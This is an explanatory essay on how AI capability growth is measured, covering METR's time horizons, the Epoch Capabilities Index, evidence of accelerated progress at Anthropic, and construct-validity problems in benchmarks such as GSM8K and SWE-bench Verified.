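The left side is the log-odds of success. The slope *β* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles, and *α* sets the height of the curve. METR estimates both separately for each model, giving less weight to each task in a large family so that one kind of task doesn't dominate. The log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

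### Reading the curve for one model

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. These two points are enough to roughly reconstruct the curve.

From 27 to 289 minutes, task length doubles log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42 times. Over that range, the log-odds of success fall from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 (80% success, or four-to-one odds) to zero (50% success), or about 0.41 per doubling.

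A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds of success are about 0.92, or a predicted success rate of 71%. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon and has a predicted success rate of 43%. These percentages are only illustrative, because METR fits its curve to results on all the tasks, not to two published points.

The curve is surprisingly flat. The model is still more than half as likely to complete a task that takes eight times as long. If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, like the earlier example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The reported 80% horizon is less than a third of that. The model fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than it would at a constant failure rate, so length can't be the only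 thing that makes a task hard for it.

METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, fit this explanation. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore fell between the steady agent and the erratic agent, which both complete half their tasks.

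The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks independently. If a new model solves more of the very long tasks, the curve may flatten, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks. METR discusses this effect in a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, written by one of the method's main developers. GPT-5's 50% horizon on the original suite was 138 minutes. A model with that horizon and a slope of 0.59 would have an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the same as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is therefore not enough to conclude that it was no more dependable than its predecessors.

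METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. The reconstructed curve would put it at about seven seconds for Opus 4.5, but that figure is unreliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve far from 50%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Nearly all of those tasks would have to be free of errors. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

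METR says some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to detect. It also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. Even if a person has to step in half as often, the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

A task horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a model runs. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish five hours of a person's work in one hour. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a piece of code in one go.

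### Seven months, four months or three

To get a growth rate, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. The method could have produced a flat or irregular series, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. In the March 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

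The original release put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) then issued Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and a different harness, and compared the two versions over several periods. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty in the curve fit that discourages extreme parameter values. Two days later, Cotra (2026) gave an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

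| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | 50% horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite (March 2025, with models added until November 2025) | 170, including 14 of 8 hours or more | 196 days since 2019; 165 since 2023; 109 since 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5: 4 h 49 min |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | 228, including 31 of 8 hours or more | 196 days since 2019; 131 since 2023; 89 since 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 h 20 min |
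| Correction (March 2026) | Unchanged | – | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 h |
| Update (20 November 2026) | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | Growth still exponential for some capabilities | – |

The seven-month doubling time is the average since 2019. It is a little over four months when measured from 2023 and about three when measured from 2024. These differences are larger when expressed as annual growth. A doubling time of 196 days means the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, 131 days means about sevenfold, and 89 days means about 17-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary on the January release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

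The estimated growth rate also depends on the mix of tasks. When METR switched to a new task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR hadn't retested any model from before 2023 and reused the old values for those.

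A calculation with two models shows how large the effect can be. The first version of GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. On the original suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 138, or 4.7 doublings, one every 6.2 months. On the new suite, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, or 5.9 doublings, one every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old suite and 107 to 161 for the new one. But these intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs, so the intervals are wider than this comparison calls for.

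Changing the harness had a smaller effect. METR ran five models on the original tasks in both the old and new harnesses. OpenAI's o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These shifts are well within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to chance.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, although models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite. METR needed them because by the spring of 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do.

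### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR could establish that it was better than its predecessors but had little basis for an upper limit on its horizon.

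The estimate of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its results, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. When few tasks are long enough for a model to fail, each estimate depends heavily on whether the draw includes them, so the estimates vary more and the interval is wider.

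Even the earlier estimate for Opus 4.5, from the original task suite, had an interval running from under two hours to more than 20. METR's January note says "I really have no idea" whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since an unusually easy sample of tasks raises every model's estimate, but the note says there is still little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

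The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. If those estimates are wrong in the same direction, they can distort measurements of recent growth in particular. METR credited this point to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, in its January note.

Uncertainty about how long the longer tasks take is a serious problem for claims about growth over the past half-year, but a fairly small one for claims about several years. Lee gives rounded horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Suppose the time estimates for long tasks are twice as high as they should be, while those for shorter tasks are right, so that the correct horizon for Opus 4.6 is six hours. In the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon would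 then have doubled once instead of twice, making the doubling time six months instead of three. Over the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the same correction would only change the doubling time from 4.7 months to 5.4.

The projected date for reaching a given horizon depends on both the starting horizon and the growth rate. In METR's original 2025 paper, the long-run trend reached a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days, in June 2027 if it doubled every 131 days, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. For the 131-day doubling time, the confidence interval for the starting horizon alone gives dates from August 2026 to late 2027. All of these dates are years before 2030, so the original forecast looks too cautious about this measure even at the slowest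 of these growth rates.

### Whose hours?

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. The people METR hires are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without prior context. Someone who had worked on the same codebase for a year would know where to look and could skip much of the reading. METR therefore says its times probably overestimate what an expert would need in everyday work, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

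In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports an estimate that specialists in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast. At that extreme, the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 would shrink to 72 minutes of a specialist's time. This objection matters to a company that wants to know whether the model can replace an afternoon of its senior engineer's work.

This affects the growth rate much less. If specialists were ten times as fast on every task, every model's horizon would be a tenth as long, and the line on the logarithmic chart would move down without changing its slope. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so at a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach any given horizon about 14 months later when measured against specialists. METR makes a similar argument for its timings. Its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, and it argues that even timing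 errors that vary with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

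Some of the errors make models look worse than they are. If a contractor gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person longer than six hours, but METR's average leaves the attempt out. METR did this because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would also make tasks look longer, by about 25% according to METR. Both adjustments are much smaller than a tenfold gap between contractors and specialists, but they show that METR didn't consistently choose the method that made models look best.

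METR would underestimate the growth rate if it gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones, and recent models would get horizons that are too low. ErnestScribbler needed more data to test for this bias and has asked METR for it.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart to imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading too. Its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it says that an eight-hour horizon on them doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which are closer to ordinary work.

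METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to work from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. By that ratio, a model with Opus 4.5's 289-minute horizon on software would have a horizon of only three to seven minutes on visual tasks. METR also found similar exponential growth in the other fields. If the horizon for visual computer use doubled every seven months, it would reach software's current level in about three to four years.

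A horizon may not make sense for some sets of tasks, because the method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable stand-in for hours of work, and METR said in its January note that it could not explain the result. The relationship is uneven even on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for models barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time.

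Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. People usually work with others on projects that last months, whereas METR's tasks up to January 2026 were all self-contained and none involved going back and forth with a person. A three-year horizon might mean that a model can do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. METR says it can't tell from its tasks which of these would be true.

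Forecasts of that period also depend on whether each doubling will take less time than the one before. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the parameter that governs this can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

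## Has capability growth broken from its earlier trend?

We can show that AI models are improving by ranking them, but to show that they are improving faster than before, we need a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Researchers have no such scale for general AI capability, so every claim that progress has sped up depends partly on a choice of units.

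### Slowing, steady or accelerating?

Ranking models doesn't help show whether capability growth has broken from its earlier trend, because the ranking depends on how often companies release models. A company that releases a year's improvements as ten small updates instead of one new model adds ten places to the top of the ranking instead of one, even though its model at the end of the year is the same.

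Test scores contain more information than ranks, but the size of a gap between two scores depends on how we express it. The table shows four invented models, released a year apart, that take the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 67% | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 |
| D | 89% | 8 to 1 | 3 |

Progress is slowing if measured in percentage points, with yearly gains of 17, 13 and 9. It is accelerating if measured in odds, which rise by 1, then 2, then 4, and steady if measured in doublings of the odds. All three columns describe the same results and rank the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the results which column measures ability.

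A model with a two-hour time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, because hours of human work aren't units of ability. METR's corrected figures give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On METR's logarithmic chart, the same update is 1.3 doublings, which seems much more reasonable, but using a logarithmic scale is also a choice.

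The same thing happens with people. A maths problem that takes a doctoral student an hour might take a bright school-leaver a year of study. The doctoral student is better at maths, but probably not thousands of times better. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, a model whose ability grows steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

A sharp bend is less sensitive to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Suppose *y* is a model's capability on one scale and *g*(*y*) is its capability on another. The slope on the second scale is *g*′(*y*) × d*y*/d*t*. If d*y*/d*t* doubles on some date, the slope on the second scale doubles too, because *g*′(*y*) is the same just before and just after. A smooth change of scale therefore can't create or remove a sharp bend, although it can change growth rates averaged over a year or more. A scale with its own kink can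 create or remove one, so when a trend bends we should check whether the kind of test changed at the same point.

### The flat stretch in METR's data

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In their October 2026 re-analysis of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian drop this assumption. Their equation is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*).

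As before, *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and each model has its own *α*. The new term, *f*, is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. It can only rise or stay level, and all models share the same *f* and *β*, so *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI.

A second version of their analysis lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and tasks from one family be unusually hard or easy together. It also accounts for a model's repeated runs on a task tending to agree. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so repeated runs add less information than the same number of independent runs would.

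Because more flexible curves can fit noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their splines to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both versions of the spline predicted better on average than a straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the straight line and the splines nearly coincide.

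The function *f* is almost flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that models gain one unit of ability every six months, and that each doubling of the horizon takes one unit outside the flat stretch but only a quarter of a unit inside it. The horizon would double every six months until it reached two minutes, then every six weeks until it reached 30 minutes, and then every six months again. The chart would show a sharp burst of progress even though ability grew at a constant rate. The leading models did cross the range from two to 30 minutes between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, which includes the period when METR's doubling time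 shortened.

But the flat stretch probably doesn't explain the shorter doubling time, because METR's straight-line method uses a model's results on tasks of every length, which limits the influence of one unusual range. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their own estimates of each leading model's ability, *α*, to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to plot ability on METR's tasks, labelled in hours. A straight line on it still indicates steady growth in that ability, and a steeper one faster growth. The hour labels are less trustworthy, especially between two and 30 minutes, where some of Nguyen and Fithian's horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

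In their equation, equal steps in *α* have a definite meaning because each adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. The last column of the table above uses this scale. It applies only to METR's tasks, not to programming in general, and it may fail for longer tasks. The current suite stops at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it doesn't, the horizon trend could bend again without any change in how fast models improve.

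### One index from about 50 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks. It is a single score per model, estimated from many benchmarks combined by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values of all three that best fit the available scores.

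This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, one older and one newer. An early model scores 50% on the older benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A later model scores 88% on the older benchmark, so its capability is two units above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 27% on the newer benchmark, so its capability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. The newer benchmark is therefore three units harder than the older one. If a third model scores 50% on the newer benchmark, it is three units more capable than the early model.

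The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after rescaling the index. A 10% higher ECI therefore doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable, but we can compare gains in points over different periods, provided the S-shaped curve fits every benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can combine so many tests because it isn't tied to an outside measure such as human time, but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

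Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

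The ECI and METR's horizons agree fairly well. *The Real World vs the Graphs* offers a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year is a doubling every 7.5 months, and 15 points a year is a doubling every 4 months. METR's doubling times are close to both, though they are for the 50% horizon. The rule also explains why growth looks less dramatic on the ECI chart than on a chart of horizons in hours, because a straight line in ECI points corresponds to an exponential curve in hours.

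This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures may have started testing different things in 2024. Many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as the first reasoning models. Adding them to an index gives more weight to the skills in which the newest models had improved most. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that require many steps, and leading models progressed from the short tasks to the longer ones in the same period.

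Tasks with many steps magnify small improvements, as in the earlier example of the 20-step job, so steady improvement could produce faster growth in scores once the tests consist mainly of such tasks. WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, was the measure that didn't show the acceleration Epoch found, which fits this explanation.

However, one exception is weak evidence, and the ECI accounts for sharper benchmarks by estimating a separate *a* for each. That correction works if the S-shaped curve is right for every benchmark, which nobody has established. The 90% figure could well be too high, but changes in the tests would have to account for nearly half of the recent growth to eliminate the acceleration.

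The ECI's growth rate rose once but has not risen further since 2024. Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, close to its earlier figure of 15.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic?

Most of the evidence for a more recent break comes from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR measured progress with the AECI, a version of the ECI that also covers Anthropic's unreleased models.

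According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of Anthropic's earlier progress in one. In its broader conclusion, METR compares current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of that period came after the acceleration in the ECI, so this would be a second speed-up on top of the first.

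The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case 1.9 may exaggerate the change. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparisons between companies less reliable.

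METR also warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and could overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterward look fast by comparison.

Anthropic's released models are weaker evidence of a break. By the company's own figures, its leading models up to Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but was only one point above the trend, or less than a month ahead. It was also less capable than Mythos Preview, so it didn't move the frontier. From these models alone, one could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had made one unusually good model and that its underlying rate of progress was unchanged.

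It would also be reasonable to conclude that the rate had nearly doubled. Six months of growth at 1.9 times the old rate would put a model a little over five months ahead of the old trend, which is about where Mythos Preview was roughly half a year after October 2025. The evidence for the faster trend comes from later, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Infobae says that Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer unreleased models.

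Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

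An independent evaluator with access to internal data is still much more reliable than a company's own account, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Its report is good evidence that something changed at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that capability growth changed across the industry. *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders without speeding up the frontier, which would fit both the steady ECI and METR's lower figure for all developers.

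*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other interpretations, including a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks, models trained to do well on the measures used, and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. If Anthropic optimised its models for the index, the 1.9 figure could greatly overstate the improvement in general capability. A shift towards reinforcement learning could have made the models truly better, but that source of growth might soon run out.

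### More AI or more money?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of the number. *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. A laboratory that hires more people and runs more experiments should make faster progress even if its AI tools don't improve.

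METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, didn't cause the acceleration. That doesn't rule out their explanation, because a laboratory also needs computing power to test ideas before it uses them in a new model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a separate argument about this research computing. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

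software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour while the company doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, since the exponents add up to 1. The extra labour alone would make progress 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, so AI's direct contribution would be less than half of the gain. To double the pace without more compute, the company would need about 3.5 times as much labour.

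Tadepalli concludes that accounting for growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under 50%, and says this result doesn't depend on the particular equation he uses. But he points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computing power for them. Some of the spending may therefore be an indirect effect of AI, so any estimate of AI's share depends on how much Anthropic would have spent without it.

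A lasting rise in the rate of capability growth is a discontinuity in capability whether the cause is better AI, more chips or more staff. But the cause matters for predicting what comes next. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling the pace again would require doubling both inputs again, or increasing one of them by even more. Better AI could supply some of the labour, but the company would still have to pay for the chips.

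### Which kind of break?

The best-supported discontinuity is a rise in the growth rate of capability in 2024, which appears in several measures and has persisted through many releases from several companies. Taken at face value, the measurements show capability growing at nearly twice the old rate from April 2024 to September 2026, which put the leading models about two years ahead of the earlier trend. That is well short of the ten years AI Impacts required for its list of jumps. The main doubt is how much of the rise came from changes in the tests.

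There is little sign of a sudden jump in the level of capability. Mythos Preview might count as one on Anthropic's index, but it was only about five months ahead of the earlier trend, and judging by the unreleased models, it seems to have been the start of faster growth.

Given METR's access, it is more likely than not that capability growth at Anthropic has sped up a second time since late 2025, but it is too early to conclude that the speedup will last or that it applies to the whole industry. If the ECI frontier speeds up by the same factor, it will gain about 27 points in a year instead of 14, and the difference should be visible in public data once companies release their newer models.

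## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they claim to measure?

A faster rise in benchmark scores means a faster rise in capability only if the benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence, which they cannot observe directly as they can height. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955 to deal with this problem. A construct is an ability or trait that we can only infer from behaviour, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the intended construct.

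### A consistent test of the wrong thing

Suppose a girl who has just moved from Brazil to England takes a maths test made up of word problems. She hardly reads English, and she scores 20%, then 20% again a week later. The test is consistent, but in her case it mostly measures how well she reads English. Repeating it wouldn't reveal this, but giving her the same questions in Portuguese would.

A school can't observe a pupil's true maths ability and compare it with her test score, so it needs indirect evidence that the test measures that ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two kinds. Scores on two maths tests should agree closely (convergent validity), and they should agree less closely with scores on a history test (discriminant validity). If AI models' scores on one maths benchmark predicted their history trivia scores just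 as well as they predicted scores on another maths benchmark, we would have no reason to say that either maths benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular.

Validity also depends on what someone concludes from a score. The girl's 20% poorly reflects her ability in maths, but it may accurately predict how she will cope in next week's maths lesson, which will also be in English.

### Four faults

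*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, to show what can go wrong with a benchmark. Its creators present GSM8K as a test of informal reasoning, but say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A model that fails a problem may have misread it or reasoned badly, and its score is the same either way. An unclear target is an even bigger problem when a benchmark tests a quality like "harmlessness", which people define in many different ways.

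The tasks may also be a poor sample of the ability. A benchmark might reuse questions from AIME, an American maths exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle large numbers, which is hard for language models.

Even with the right tasks, a benchmark can score answers incorrectly. If the answer key contains a mistake, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point. A rule that accepts only an exact match might also reject 0.5 because the key has 1/2.

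Finally, a model can gain points without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Language models learn from internet text that may include a benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. When researchers gave models new problems similar to those in GSM8K, scores fell significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years. Even without cheating, developers who keep the training methods that raise a popular score and drop the others gradually select methods that suit that benchmark.

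Mistakes in an answer key hold scores down and eventually flatten the trend in scores, even if models are still improving. Contamination can make scores rise while ability stays the same.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of how well models solve school maths problems, despite its faults. They are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

### How often do researchers check?

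For the same paper, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced the articles to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then kept those that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a long list of questions about each.

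Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. This was a low bar, since a suggestion that the design better reflected users' intentions could be enough. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can't tell a real difference from chance. On a test of 100 independent questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so a four-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

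The percentages are approximate. Two experts separately answered the questions for a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024. A benchmark may also be valid even if its creators offered no evidence that it is. Someone has to go through a benchmark's tasks one by one to find out how misleading a particular score is.

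### Correct code that fails

OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench that it had published in August 2024. The benchmark has 500 bugs, and the model has to fix each one without seeing the tests used to grade the fix. Some of these are tests that the old code failed, and others check that everything else still works. The fix has to pass both kinds.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a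 correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single bug in a maths library, but its tests checked the fixes for three, because a programmer had originally repaired all three together.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%, just below *AI 2027*'s forecast for mid-2025. Faulty tasks can't explain the whole shortfall from the forecast, because the actual score was nine points below 84%.

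Models can exceed the ceiling if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the fact that a particular version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from the task's ID alone, with the correct line numbers.

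OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software development. That is plausible for the last few points, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Contamination, where models have seen the benchmark's fixes in training, is a less convincing explanation for the earlier climb from the low single digits. The fixes were already public when developers trained the weaker models, although larger models may memorise more. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch AI had once called its error rate relatively low.

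OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the advice, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and found 200 broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249.

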